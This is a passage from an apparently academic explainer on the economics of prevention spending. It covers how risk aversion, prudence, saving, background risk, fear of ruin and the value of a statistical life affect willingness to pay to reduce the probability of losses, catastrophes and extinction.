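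In the earlier example, a person with 200 can pay 10 to cut the chance of losing 100 from 20% to 10%. Prevention involves a spread that adds 20 to the variance and a contraction that removes 720. The spread and an equally large part of the contraction together increase downside risk. The rest of the contraction removes 700 from the variance without changing the mean, which every risk-averse person likes. For someone with logarithmic utility, this reduction in risk easily outweighs the added downside risk, so they pay for prevention.

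When the person pays 10 to cut the probability from 90% to 80%, the spread adds 720 to the variance and the contraction removes only 20. Apart from the increase in downside risk, the net effect is therefore a spread that adds 700 to the variance. Someone who is risk-averse and prudent dislikes both the spread and the increase in downside risk, and so declines to pay.

The price of a safety measure rarely equals the reduction in expected loss, so buying one usually raises or lowers average wealth. A cheap enough measure can appeal to a prudent person even if it also increases the variance of their wealth.

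### Rare disasters

Most disasters that people try to prevent are unlikely even without prevention, and Eeckhoudt and Gollier's theorem does not determine how much a risk-averse and prudent person will spend on preventing these. The theorem therefore does not imply that prudent people spend less than risk-neutral people on preventing floods or industrial accidents.

For a given loss that leaves the person some wealth, every risk-averse person spends more than a risk-neutral one if the probability is low enough. As pₙ approaches zero, the net gain from one more unit of spending approaches M − u′(g), which is positive under risk aversion because money is worth more on average between b and g than at g. With wealth of 200 and a 1% chance of losing 100, a risk-neutral person would pay 1 per percentage point for a small cut in that chance. A person with logarithmic utility would pay 1.37 and a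 person with θ = 3 would pay 2.80, even though both are prudent and the person with θ = 3 is more so.

For larger losses, the probability must be lower still. If the loss would reduce wealth from 200 to 10, the threshold for θ = 3 is 2.6%. A person with θ = 3 who faces a 5% chance of such a loss would therefore spend less on preventing it than a risk-neutral person.

### How much prudence is compatible with higher spending

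Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, looked for a condition under which a prudent person spends more than a risk-neutral one when pₙ is below one half. They assumed that absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, falls as wealth rises. A risk-averse person then spends more if their absolute prudence at wealth b is at most

(1 − 2pₙ) / (pₙL).

Their proof starts with a loss of zero and increases it gradually to L. Let y be the size of the loss so far, and define

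H(y) = u(g) − u(g − y) − y [pₙ u′(g − y) + (1 − pₙ) u′(g)].

At y = L, this is L times the net gain from one more unit of spending, so the person spends more than the risk-neutral person if H(L) is positive. Both H and its slope are zero when y is zero. H will therefore be positive at L if its second derivative is positive all the way from zero to L. That second derivative is

(1 − 2pₙ)[−u″(g − y)] − pₙ y u‴(g − y),

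which is positive when absolute prudence at g − y is below (1 − 2pₙ)/(pₙy). The condition is hardest to meet at y = L, because the limit is lowest there and absolute prudence is highest. It is enough to check that one point.

Unlike the probability threshold of Jullien and colleagues, the limit on absolute prudence is the same for everyone who faces the same loss and probability. Li and Dionne suggest that, once researchers have chosen a utility function, they could test the condition using the loss, its probability and the person's wealth. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so people who don't meet it may still spend more. The table compares the highest probability that meets the condition with the exact threshold, for a person whose wealth is 200 if no loss occurs.

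| Utility | Loss | Highest probability meeting the condition | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 25.0% | 38.6% |
| θ = 3 | 100 | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Logarithmic | 190 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| θ = 3 | 190 | 1.3% | 2.6% |

As the probability or size of the loss approaches zero, the limit on absolute prudence rises without bound. Li and Dionne acknowledge that this may seem paradoxical given Eeckhoudt and Gollier's result. They point out that very few real risks have a probability above one half, and that catastrophes and environmental disasters combine a large loss with a very low probability.

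Li and Dionne also explain the trade-off in terms of skewness. When the probability of loss is below one half, more prevention usually lowers the variance of wealth, which a risk-averse person likes. But it also makes the skewness of wealth more negative, which they say a prudent person dislikes. For example, cutting the probability from 20% to 10% lowers the variance from 1,600 to 900 and moves the skewness from −1.5 to −2.67.

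This explanation is only approximate, because skewness is measured relative to the variance. The average cubed distance from the mean, before dividing by the cube of the standard deviation, rises from −96,000 to −72,000, a change in the direction prudent people like. Skewness is a reliable guide to downside risk for gambles with two outcomes if the mean and variance stay the same, as they do in Peter's example.

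### Comparing two prudent people

Eeckhoudt and Gollier use a risk-neutral benchmark, but we may also want to compare two people who are both risk-averse and prudent. According to Peter, Chiu found in 2000 that the probability threshold for willingness to pay depends partly on a person's aversion to downside risk.

Chiu (2005), in *Degree of downside risk aversion and self-protection*, compared people by their absolute prudence. According to Peter's summary, if a small change in prevention leaves average wealth unchanged, the person with lower absolute prudence spends more on prevention.

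The net gain from one more unit is M − [pₙ u′(b) + (1 − pₙ) u′(g)]. Adding a constant to marginal utility at every level of wealth raises M and the term in brackets equally, so the net gain stays the same. Multiplying marginal utility by a positive number does not change the sign of the net gain. The decision therefore depends only on how curved marginal utility is. Absolute prudence is the right measure because it measures this curvature in the same way that absolute risk aversion measures the curvature of utility.

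The more risk-averse of two people can therefore spend more on prevention if they are also less prudent. Suppose A has exponential utility with absolute risk aversion of 0.01, and B has logarithmic utility. As wealth rises from 100 to 200, A's absolute risk aversion stays at 0.01, while B's falls from 0.01 to 0.005. A's absolute prudence also stays at 0.01, while B's falls from 0.02 to 0.01. If each has a 40% chance of losing 100 out of 200, A would pay about 1.02 per percentage point for a small cut in that chance and B about 0.99, so at a price of 1 per percentage point only A, who is more risk-averse, would buy it.

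When prevention also changes average wealth, absolute prudence is no longer enough to determine who spends more. Peter (2020) handles this case by applying Eeckhoudt and Gollier's method to a risk-averse reference person. The transformation k replaces u, and p̂, the share of the marginal cost that falls in the loss state, replaces pₙ. If p̂ is one half, everyone whose k has a positive third derivative spends less than the reference person, and everyone for whom it is negative spends more.

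A person with θ = 3 spends more on prevention than a person with θ = 2 if p̂ is below one half, and less if it is above. The comparison depends only on p̂ because k is quadratic for these two values of θ, so its third derivative is zero. If the outcomes are 200 and 100, a unit of money is worth four times as much to the person with θ = 2 after a loss as without one, so p̂ reaches one half when the probability of loss is 20%. At that probability, both people would pay 1.25 per percentage point for a small reduction in the probability of loss.

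Economists disagree on how to measure the strength of downside risk aversion. Some use absolute prudence, while others use u‴/u′, which equals absolute prudence multiplied by absolute risk aversion. A more prudent person can have a lower u‴/u′ than someone else if they are much less risk-averse. Peter finds that the exact conditions for higher or lower spending depend on the measure, but the general pattern is the same. Greater risk aversion and greater downside risk aversion both tend to reduce spending when p̂ is above one half, and their effects tend to offset each other when it is below one half.

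### Health risks and measures that also limit damage

Similar results hold for health risks. In *A fresh look at primary prevention for health risks*, Peter finds that greater downside risk aversion always lowers optimal prevention, while the effect of greater risk aversion depends on a probability threshold.

Peter and Zhang (2026), in *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection*, find that prudence also lowers spending on measures that reduce both the probability of a loss and its size, such as good brakes. As with pure prevention, risk aversion lowers this spending when the probability is above a threshold and raises it when the probability is below.

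Prevention may also be less attractive when a financial loss tends to coincide with other misfortunes. *Cross-Prudence and Optimal Prevention* (Li, Peter and Zhou, 2026) studies people who prefer to face a risk in one area of life when things are going well in another, a preference known as cross-prudence. If the financial and non-financial risks are positively correlated, cross-prudence lowers spending on prevention. A risk-averse person may then spend less than a risk-neutral person, who would minimise expected cost, even when the probability of loss is below one half. Many ordinary risks are correlated in this way. For example, an accident that causes someone to lose income often damages their health as well.

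Most of these comparisons assume that expected utility has a single peak as spending grows. This may fail if small amounts of prevention achieve nothing, as with a flood wall that is useless until it reaches a certain height. Zhang, Peter and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Risk Aversion and Optimal Prevention*. They find that greater risk aversion still always raises spending on damage limitation, and they give conditions under which it also raises spending on prevention.

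The negative effect of prudence also requires that the person pay for prevention in the same period as the possible loss. When the person pays in an earlier period, prudence raises spending, and *Disentangling risk and time for optimal prevention* (2026) confirms this for a broad class of preferences.

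## Paying now to prevent a later loss

People often pay for prevention long before the possible loss. A homeowner buys an alarm now to deter burglars for the next fifteen years, and a city builds a flood wall years before the next big storm. Peter finds it almost puzzling that economists included this delay in models of insurance in 1984 but in models of prevention only in 2009. The delay reverses the effect of prudence only if people cannot save.

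### Menegatti's two-period model

Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, studied a person with a certain income of w₁ now and w₂ later. The person pays e now and later loses L with probability p(e), so they maximise

u(w₁ − e) + p(e) u(w₂ − L) + (1 − p(e)) u(w₂).

The first-order condition is

−p′(e) [u(w₂) − u(w₂ − L)] = u′(w₁ − e).

The marginal gain on the left has the same form as in the one-period model. The marginal cost on the right is a single term because the money comes out of income that is certain. Someone who pays and still suffers the loss ends up with w₂ − L, the same as if they had not paid. Prudent people disliked prevention in the one-period model because it made the worst outcome worse, which no longer happens.

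The benchmark is again a risk-neutral person who does not discount the future, spends eₙ and faces a remaining loss probability of pₙ. A risk-averse person who also spends eₙ gains from spending one more unit if M − u′(w₁ − eₙ) is positive, where M is again the average marginal utility of money between the two later outcomes.

The sign depends partly on how rich the person is now. Someone who is poor today and expects to be rich later has a reason to put off any expense, even one that has nothing to do with risk. Menegatti removed this motive by assuming that

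w₁ − eₙ = w₂ − pₙL,

so that consumption now equals average consumption later. The net gain from one more unit then splits into two parts:

[M − u′(w₂ − ½L)] + [u′(w₂ − ½L) − u′(w₂ − pₙL)].

The left bracket is positive for a prudent person because their marginal utility falls more and more slowly as wealth rises, so its average over a range is higher than its value at the midpoint. The right bracket is positive for a risk-averse person when pₙ is below one half. A risk-averse and prudent person therefore spends more than a risk-neutral person whenever pₙ is one half or less.

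With logarithmic utility and later outcomes of 200 and 100, prudence adds 0.00026 units of utility to the net gain, but in the one-period model it subtracted 0.00057. The table assumes wealth of 200 without the loss and shows the loss probability below which a risk-averse person spends more than a risk-neutral one.

| Utility | Loss | Paying in the same period | Paying one period earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
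| Logarithmic | 100 | 38.6% | 55.7% |
| θ = 3 | 100 | 28.6% | 61.3% |
| Logarithmic | 190 | 11.3% | 71.9% |
| θ = 3 | 190 | 2.6% | 87.6% |

When people pay in advance, larger losses raise the threshold instead of lowering it, because everyone pays while they still have a comfortable income.

For some risks, people can pay for prevention both in advance and at the time of the risk. A town, for example, can raise its flood wall this year and also pay for patrols during the storm season. In *Prudence and Different Kinds of Prevention*, Menegatti (2018) modeled people choosing both together and found that, under some conditions on the loss probability, prudence tends to raise spending in advance and lower spending at the time of the risk.

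### Why saving restores the one-period results

Households can usually also prepare for a loss by saving. Peter (2017), in *Optimal self-protection in two periods*, added saving to Menegatti's model. The person saves s now and receives Rs later, or borrows if s is negative, and multiplies later utility by a discount factor β. They maximise

u(w₁ − e − s) + β [p(e) u(w₂ + Rs − L) + (1 − p(e)) u(w₂ + Rs)].

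Let g be later wealth without the loss, w₂ + Rs, and let b be g − L. The best level of saving satisfies

u′(w₁ − e − s) = βR [p(e) u′(b) + (1 − p(e)) u′(g)],

and the best level of prevention satisfies

−βp′(e) [u(g) − u(b)] = u′(w₁ − e − s).

Since both expressions equal the marginal utility of money now, we can combine them:

−p′(e) [u(g) − u(b)] = R [p(e) u′(b) + (1 − p(e)) u′(g)].

If the interest rate is zero (R = 1), this is the first-order condition of the one-period model. Money spent on prevention could have been saved and would still have been available after a loss, so paying for prevention does leave the victim poorer. Peter found that all of Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results hold again, including the negative effect of prudence.

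Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has 150 now and an even chance of 100 or 200 later, and spending one more unit of money on prevention now would cut the probability of loss by one percentage point. Without saving, that reduction is worth 1.04 to them, so they buy it. If they can save at no interest, they put aside 7.9, because the risk makes an extra unit of money more valuable on average later than now. Saving leaves them with only 142 to spend today, so they give up more utility for each unit they spend on prevention. It also narrows the utility gap between loss and no loss, because they will be richer in both cases. The same reduction is now worth only 0.93, so they don't buy it.

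Saving discourages prevention less when the loss is unlikely. If the chance of loss is 10% and the person has 190 now, saving lowers the value of the unit from 1.32 to 1.25, but they buy it either way.

### More curved utility and the ability to pay

Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, compared people whose utility functions differ in curvature. They found that, in the model without saving, a person with more curved utility spends more on prevention if and only if their current consumption is high enough. The same condition applies to damage limitation, although in the one-period model more risk-averse people always buy more of it.

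The method of Dionne and Eeckhoudt shows why. Once we rescale the second person's utility k(u) as before, both people value a small cut in the loss probability equally. They differ only in how much they mind paying now, and the second person's net gain from one more unit is

u′(c₁) [1 − k′(u(c₁))],

where c₁ is the reference person's current consumption. The slope of k is above one at w₂ − L and below one at w₂, so it passes through one somewhere in between. For later outcomes of 200 and 100, a person with θ = 3 spends more than a person with logarithmic utility if current consumption is above about 136. The loss probability does not enter this comparison directly.

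People who expect to grow much richer may therefore spend little on prevention. Suppose a person has 100 now and will have 300 later, or 200 if they suffer the loss. For a small cut in the probability of loss, a risk-neutral person would pay 1 per percentage point, someone with logarithmic utility would pay 0.41, and someone with θ = 3 would pay 0.07. The person with θ = 3 is more averse to the later risk but also more reluctant to give up money while they are poor, and the second effect is larger.

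When Hofmann and Peter let people in their model save or borrow, the one-period results held again. People with more curved utility always spent more on limiting damage, but they spent more on prevention only when the loss was unlikely enough.

### Separating dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption

In these models, the curvature of u measures both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. To a person with θ = 3, a unit of money is worth eight times as much when they have 100 as when they have 200. If a coin toss decides which amount they get, the factor of eight describes how strongly they dislike risk. If they are certain to have 100 now and 200 later, it means they would give up one unit now only in return for eight later. A single θ cannot describe someone who strongly dislikes risk but hardly minds uneven consumption, or the reverse.

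One solution, due to Kreps and Porteus and to Selden in 1978, uses two functions. A function ψ describes attitudes to risk and turns the uncertain later consumption into its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person likes equally well. The function u then describes how they weigh this amount against consumption now. The person maximises

u(c₁) + βu(ψ⁻¹(E[ψ(c₂)])),

where c₁ and c₂ are consumption now and later and E denotes the average over possible outcomes. If u and ψ are the same, this is Menegatti's model.

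*Disentangling risk and time for optimal prevention*, by Chi, Peter and Qi, uses these preferences. When people can save, the paper finds that only the curvature of marginal utility matters. Combining the conditions for saving and prevention, as before, gives

−p′(e) [ψ(g) − ψ(b)] = R [p(e) ψ′(b) + (1 − p(e)) ψ′(g)].

The function u no longer appears, so dislike of uneven consumption affects prevention only by changing how much people save, which in turn changes g and b. For example, if ψ is quadratic and pₙ is one half, a person spends the same on prevention as a risk-neutral person, however much they dislike uneven consumption.

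Huber (2022), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, objects to this way of separating the two attitudes because someone with these preferences may choose an option that gives them lower lifetime utility whatever happens. In one of Huber's simulations without saving, greater risk aversion raises spending on damage limitation until the coefficient of relative risk aversion reaches 17, then lowers it. Most estimates of the coefficient lie between 1 and 5, so this reversal may matter little in practice.

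Huber prefers an approach that Kihlstrom and Mirman proposed in 1974. The person adds up utility over both periods and then applies a concave function φ to the total, maximising the average value of φ(u(c₁) + u(c₂)). Making φ more concave increases risk aversion without changing how the person ranks any two streams of consumption that are certain. The first-order condition for prevention becomes

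−p′(e) [φ(U_N) − φ(U_L)] = u′(w₁ − e) [p(e) φ′(U_L) + (1 − p(e)) φ′(U_N)],

where U_N and U_L are lifetime utility without and with the loss. This has the same structure as the one-period condition. A person who pays now and suffers the loss anyway has the worst possible lifetime, and the payment has made it worse.

Huber finds that the one-period results for greater risk aversion, including the probability threshold for prevention, hold with or without saving. Suppose one person maximises the average of ln c₁ + ln c₂ and another the average of −1/(c₁c₂). They make the same choices when there is no risk, but the second is more risk-averse. If later consumption is 200 without the loss and 100 with it, and neither person can save, the second spends more on prevention when the probability of loss is below 44.3%. This threshold doesn't depend on current consumption, unlike in Hofmann and Peter's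 comparison, where more curved utility also made people dislike uneven consumption more.

The choice between these approaches is still open. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, looked for preferences that separate attitudes toward time and risk, lead people to stick to their plans, and leave them indifferent to when they learn the outcome of a risk. They found the exact conditions under which all three are possible in a standard consumption and investment problem.

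### Other risks to income

People considering prevention usually also face risks they cannot prevent, which economists call background risks. For a prudent person, a background risk can make prevention more or less attractive, depending on when it occurs. Suppose utility is logarithmic and later wealth is 200 without a loss or 100 with one. If a coin toss will also add or remove 50 later, the utility gap between loss and no loss widens by 16%, so prevention becomes more attractive. If the coin toss instead affects a current income of 150, the expected marginal utility of current income rises by 12.5%, so paying for prevention sacrifices more utility and becomes less attractive.

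Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017) found that a second risk raises spending on preventing the first, even if the two are negatively correlated. If people can spend on preventing both, the two kinds of prevention become substitutes.

Saving can reverse the effect of a later background risk. Heinzel and Peter (2022), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, simulated a person who earns $50,000 in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of losing $10,000 in the second. They compared a fixed second-period income with one that a coin toss raises or lowers by $20,000. The person's aversion coefficient is 2 for risk and 3 for uneven consumption.

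| Available tools | Spending on prevention, certain income | Spending on prevention, risky income |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention only | $417 | $927 |
| Prevention and damage limitation | $250 | $382 |
| Prevention and saving | $405 | $452 |
| All three | $241 | $50 |

When the person can use all three tools, the risky income raises saving from $149 to $4,813 and damage limitation from $161 to $380, and cuts prevention by almost four fifths. When Heinzel and Peter made the income risk more lopsided, with a small chance of a very large drop, the person stopped spending on prevention entirely. The exact amounts depend on how effective the two assumed each tool to be, and they had little data to guide those assumptions.

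These substitution effects also make it hard to infer preferences from spending on prevention. Someone might respond to a risky income by spending only a little more on prevention and putting thousands of dollars into savings. A researcher who sees only the prevention spending might wrongly conclude that this person is not prudent.

### Whether a society can save against a catastrophe

Household savings are largely claims on other people. A family that withdraws money after a fire buys goods produced by people the fire did not affect. A country can do something similar by lending abroad, provided the disaster does not reach its borrowers. The world as a whole has nobody else to lend to. It can save only by building up things such as machines, buildings and food stocks, which are useful after a catastrophe only if they survive and people can still use them.

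Peter's model with saving applies if savings survive the catastrophe, as they might in a pandemic that leaves factories and food stores intact. If the catastrophe destroys savings along with everything else, saving is a much poorer substitute for prevention.

Suppose there is no interest or discounting, and a catastrophe would destroy half of all later wealth, including savings. With logarithmic utility, each unit saved shrinks to half a unit, but what remains is worth twice as much because people are poorer. These effects cancel, so society has no reason to save more because of the risk. People consume as much now as they will later if the catastrophe does not happen. A small cut in the probability of catastrophe is worth 1.39 times the reduction in expected loss, however likely the catastrophe is. If the catastrophe would destroy 95% of wealth, the cut is worth 3.15 times the reduction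 in expected loss.

With θ = 3, people still save somewhat more because of the risk, since the half of each saved unit that survives is worth a great deal to someone who has lost half of everything. If half of all wealth is at stake, a small cut in the probability of loss is worth more than the reduction in expected loss it brings, as long as that probability is below two thirds. If savings survived and victims still ended up with half as much as everyone else, the threshold would be 28.6%.

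The ability to save matters most for the largest losses. Suppose people with θ = 3 have 190.5 now and face a 5% chance of losing 190 out of 200 later. If they cannot save, a small cut in that chance is worth about 181 times the reduction in expected loss. If they can save safely and without interest, they put aside about 47, so the loss would leave them with about 57 instead of 10. The cut is then worth only 2.3 times the reduction in expected loss.

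Menegatti's model without saving is therefore the better guide to a global catastrophe that would destroy most of what people have stored. Economists have used two-period models for risks on this scale. Peter describes a 2017 study by Berger and colleagues that treats cutting carbon emissions as prevention, paid for now to lower the probability of a climate catastrophe later. In the economist Charles Jones's model of AI safety, the spending also comes first.

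Menegatti's assumption of even consumption is harder to defend for a whole society. If people expect rapid economic growth, they are like the person with 100 now and 300 later, and they cannot consume goods that nobody has produced yet. A strong dislike of uneven consumption then lowers spending on prevention, unless the catastrophe would leave people poorer than they are today.

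## When the loss is near-total, or is death or extinction

Risk-averse people may pay very little to lower the probability of a catastrophe that would leave survivors with almost nothing, even if that probability is already small. If the catastrophe would leave no survivors, greater risk aversion always raises spending on prevention in the basic model, provided that nothing worse than ruin can happen.

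### Survivors left with almost nothing

Suppose a person with 200 has a 2% chance of losing 199. The table shows the most they would pay for three kinds of protection.

| Protection | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the probability, from 2% to 1% | 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Halve the loss, from 199 to 99.5 | 1.99 | 17.3 | 99.5 |
| Remove the risk completely | 3.98 | 20.1 | 192.9 |

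A risk-neutral person would pay up to 1.99 to halve the probability, although this would leave them 0.99 in debt if the loss happened anyway. Someone with logarithmic utility will pay less than 1, because paying 1 would leave them with nothing after a loss, and logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The person with θ = 3 will pay at most 0.29, because having 0.71 left instead of 1 doubles how bad the loss is for them, which cancels the benefit of halving its probability.

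The same people would pay far more than the risk-neutral person for the other two kinds of protection. Halving the loss leaves the victim with about 100 before the payment, and removing the risk means nobody has to pay out of their last unit.

For a very small cut in the probability, the person with logarithmic utility would pay more than the risk-neutral one, 2.13 per percentage point compared with 1.99, because the 2% risk is just below the 2.2% probability threshold for this loss. But the payment itself quickly lowers the value of further cuts. Once they have paid 0.5, another small cut is worth only 1.52 per percentage point, and once they have paid 0.9, it is worth 0.55.

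Risk aversion therefore does not always raise spending on prevention, even when the probability of loss is small. How small the probability must be for it to do so depends on how little the victim has left and how much the prevention costs. If the risk were 0.5%, a risk-neutral person would pay at most 0.50 to halve it, and the person with logarithmic utility would pay up to 0.97.

A village that can survive a flood only by living on its grain reserve faces this problem. If the villagers sell part of the reserve to pay for a higher flood wall, a flood becomes less likely but harder to survive. They avoid the problem if they can pay for the wall out of this year's harvest and leave the reserve alone, as in Menegatti's model.

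### When nobody is left to miss the money

Now suppose that the loss kills the person, or takes everything they have, however much they spent on preventing it. Let u(ruin) be the utility of this outcome. The person chooses e to maximise

p(e) u(ruin) + (1 − p(e)) u(w − e).

Spending appears only in the second term, because a dead person does not miss the money. The first-order condition is

−p′(e) [u(w − e) − u(ruin)] = (1 − p(e)) u′(w − e).

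Dividing both sides by 1 − p(e) and by the utility gap in square brackets gives

−p′(e)/(1 − p(e)) = u′(w − e)/[u(w − e) − u(ruin)].

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of survival from one more unit of spending. The right side is one divided by the fear of ruin. The fear of ruin is the utility gap between the present state and ruin, converted into money by dividing it by the marginal utility of wealth. If a person's fear of ruin is 400 and their chance of survival is 90%, they should spend another unit as long as it raises that chance by more than 0.9/400, or 0.225 percentage points.

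Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz introduced the ratio in 1977 and credited a conversation with Kenneth Arrow for their interpretation of it. In *Fear of Ruin* (2005), Foncel and Treich gave the first systematic analysis and showed that someone facing a small probability p of losing everything would pay about p times their fear of ruin to insure against it. Absolute risk aversion is not in this formula because it describes attitudes to small gains and losses.

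A risk-neutral person's fear of ruin equals their wealth, w. With constant relative risk aversion θ below 1, it is w/(1 − θ), so someone with wealth of 200 and θ = 0.5 has a fear of ruin of 400. The table shows the most that three people with wealth of 200 would pay to reduce the probability of losing everything.

| Cut in the probability of ruin | Risk-neutral | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
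| 2% to 1% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% to 10% | 22 | 42 | 75 |
| 90% to 80% | 100 | 150 | 188 |

In every row, the more risk-averse person pays more, and each person pays more for a cut from 90% to 80% than for one from 20% to 10%. When the loss was 100 out of 200, the same person would pay less for the cut from 90% to 80%, and greater risk aversion lowered the payment further.

The examples use values of θ below 1 because Foncel and Treich assume that ruin has a finite utility. If θ is 1 (logarithmic utility) or higher, zero wealth has a utility of minus infinity. Any chance of ruin then makes expected utility minus infinity too, so it can't be used to rank a 1% chance of ruin against a 2% chance. To use these functions for risks of death, economists give death a separate, finite utility.

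### Why greater risk aversion raises spending against ruin

Compare a reference person with utility u and a more risk-averse person with utility k(u), where k is increasing and concave. Between u(ruin) and u(w − e), the average slope of k is

[k(u(w − e)) − k(u(ruin))]/[u(w − e) − u(ruin)].

Because k is concave, this average is at least as large as k′(u(w − e)), the slope at the upper end of the range. Multiplying both by the utility gap and dividing by k′(u(w − e)) u′(w − e), the second person's marginal utility, gives

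[k(u(w − e)) − k(u(ruin))]/[k′(u(w − e)) u′(w − e)] ≥ [u(w − e) − u(ruin)]/u′(w − e).

The left side is the second person's fear of ruin and the right side is the reference person's. At the reference person's chosen spending, the proportional gain in survival probability from one more unit of spending, multiplied by the reference person's fear of ruin, equals one. At that same spending, the product for the second person, who is more risk-averse, is at least one, so a marginal increase in spending makes them better off or, at worst, no worse off.

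This argument does not depend on the probability of ruin or the third derivative of u. In Dionne and Eeckhoudt's condition, greater risk aversion lowered spending only through the term for a victim who had paid for protection and suffered the loss anyway, and that term is now zero.

The result also holds when expected utility has more than one peak. If we set the utility of ruin to zero for both people, each maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of surviving. Because k is concave, the ratio of the more risk-averse person's utility to the reference person's is higher at lower levels of wealth, so it rises with spending on prevention. If the reference person prefers some amount of prevention to every smaller amount, the more risk-averse person must prefer it too. The result therefore covers measures that achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, such as a flood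 wall.

Foncel and Treich show that one person can have a greater fear of ruin than another at every level of wealth and still be more willing to take some small gambles, so a greater fear of ruin does not imply greater risk aversion in the usual sense. A greater fear of ruin is enough for the result, so we do not need to know how someone feels about ordinary risks.

Two conditions matter more. First, ruin must be equally bad however much the person has spent. Foncel and Treich apply the result to a model of conflict in which each side divides its resources between production and arms, and the loser gets nothing. The side with the greater fear of ruin buys more arms and is more likely to win. In many other contests, such as lobbying for a contract, a loser who spent more ends up worse off. Foncel and Treich note that a greater fear of ruin then no longer determines who spends more.

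Second, the person must not be much poorer when they pay than they would be later. If people pay one period before the possible ruin and cannot save, the result still holds for anyone at least as well off now as they would be after surviving. Someone who expects to become much richer may put off the expense, as in Hofmann and Peter's comparison.

Prudence affects the decision if survivors face an uncertain future. Suppose someone with wealth of 200 and θ = 0.5 will gain or lose 100 on a coin toss if they survive. The coin toss lowers their fear of ruin from 400 to 346. Risk aversion makes survival with this gamble less attractive, and prudence raises the expected marginal utility of money, so both reduce spending on prevention.

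### The value of a statistical life

When ruin means death, economists express the willingness to pay for a small reduction in its probability as the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $900 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $9 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. This figure does not measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

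If money is useless to the dead, the value of a statistical life is the fear of ruin divided by the probability of survival:

[u(w) − u(ruin)]/[(1 − p) u′(w)].

The value of reducing the risk of death rises with wealth because a richer person has more to lose by dying and, if risk-averse, minds giving up a unit of money less. With θ = 0.5, doubling wealth doubles this value. By contrast, extra wealth can reduce spending on preventing a fixed loss of money.

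Most people care what happens to their money after they die. The standard model therefore gives them a second utility function v(w) for leaving wealth w to their heirs. Courbage and colleagues give the resulting formula,

[u(w) − v(w)]/[(1 − p) u′(w) + p v′(w)],

and the usual assumptions that being alive is better than being dead and that an extra unit of money is worth more to a living person.

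Under these assumptions, the value of a statistical life rises with the probability of death. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser named this the dead-anyway effect in 1996. Someone who will probably die expects little benefit from keeping their money, so they will pay more to improve their chance of survival. In the table above, a person with θ = 0.5 would pay 42 to cut the probability of ruin from 20% to 10%, but 150 to cut it from 90% to 80%.

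The effect is weaker if people care about their heirs. If an extra unit of money were worth as much to them dead as alive, the denominator would be u′(w) whatever the probability of death, and the effect would disappear. Extinction leaves no heirs, so the effect would apply at full strength to a society facing it.

Insurance can also make money left at death useful. Foncel and Treich describe a large group whose survivors share the wealth of members who die, much as in an annuity. Each survivor then has w/(1 − p), and the value of a statistical life is the fear of ruin at that higher wealth minus the higher wealth. This arrangement is impossible if everyone in the group dies at once.

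Greater risk aversion raises the fear of ruin in the proof above, but economists do not agree that more risk-averse people always place a higher value on a statistical life. In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) point out that the claim is true by definition if risk aversion means a dislike of risks to life. If it means a dislike of financial risk, they find in *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk* that the answer depends on what else about the utility function stays the same.

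### Fixing the value of life from data

The proof compares two people by applying k to the utility of every outcome, including death. Applied researchers often instead estimate the value of a statistical life from choices such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. They then pick a value of θ and set the utility of death so that the model reproduces the estimate.

Suppose we do this for several people with the same wealth w and different values of θ, so that all have the same fear of ruin before they spend anything. By construction, θ does not affect their willingness to pay for a very small cut in the risk of death. To see what happens with a larger payment, scale each person's utility so that u′(w) equals one. Everyone then has the same utility gap between life and death, which we can call V. After they spend e, their fear of ruin is

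{V − [u(w) − u(w − e)]}/u′(w − e).

With a higher θ, the marginal utility of money rises faster as wealth falls below w. Spending e therefore reduces utility by more, which lowers the numerator, and the next unit of money adds more utility, which raises the denominator. The person with the higher θ now has a lower fear of ruin and spends less on prevention.

In the next table, everyone has wealth of 200 and an initial fear of ruin of 1,200, or six times their wealth.

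| Cut in the probability of death | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 19% | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| 20% to 10% | 133 | 97 | 69 |

This order is the reverse of the earlier table's. Both calculations are correct, but they hold different things constant. In the earlier comparison, a more risk-averse person also regards death as worse in money terms. The comparison here takes the badness of death at the person's current wealth from data, so a higher θ only makes large payments more painful. This second comparison applies whenever economists price a risk with an estimated value of life, as Charles Jones does for AI.

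### When some futures are worse than extinction

So far we have assumed that ruin is the worst possible outcome. This is natural for most deaths, but some philosophers think that humanity could survive in a state worse than extinction, for example if a small group enslaved everyone else. Preventing extinction would then make the worst outcome slightly more likely, because it can happen only if humanity survives.

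Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, builds an argument about longtermism on this possibility. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are making sure that humanity has a long future and improving people's lives in it. Longtermists usually argue that reducing extinction risk does more expected good than other uses of the same money. Pettigrew accepts their account of what makes a future good but replaces expected utility with a rule that allows for risk aversion.

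The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the rule, called risk-weighted expected utility. It keeps the utilities the same but changes the weights on the outcomes. We start with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, we add the gain in utility over the one just below it, multiplied by r(P), where P is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(P) = P, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = Pᵏ with k above 1, the rule gives more weight to bad outcomes and less to good ones.

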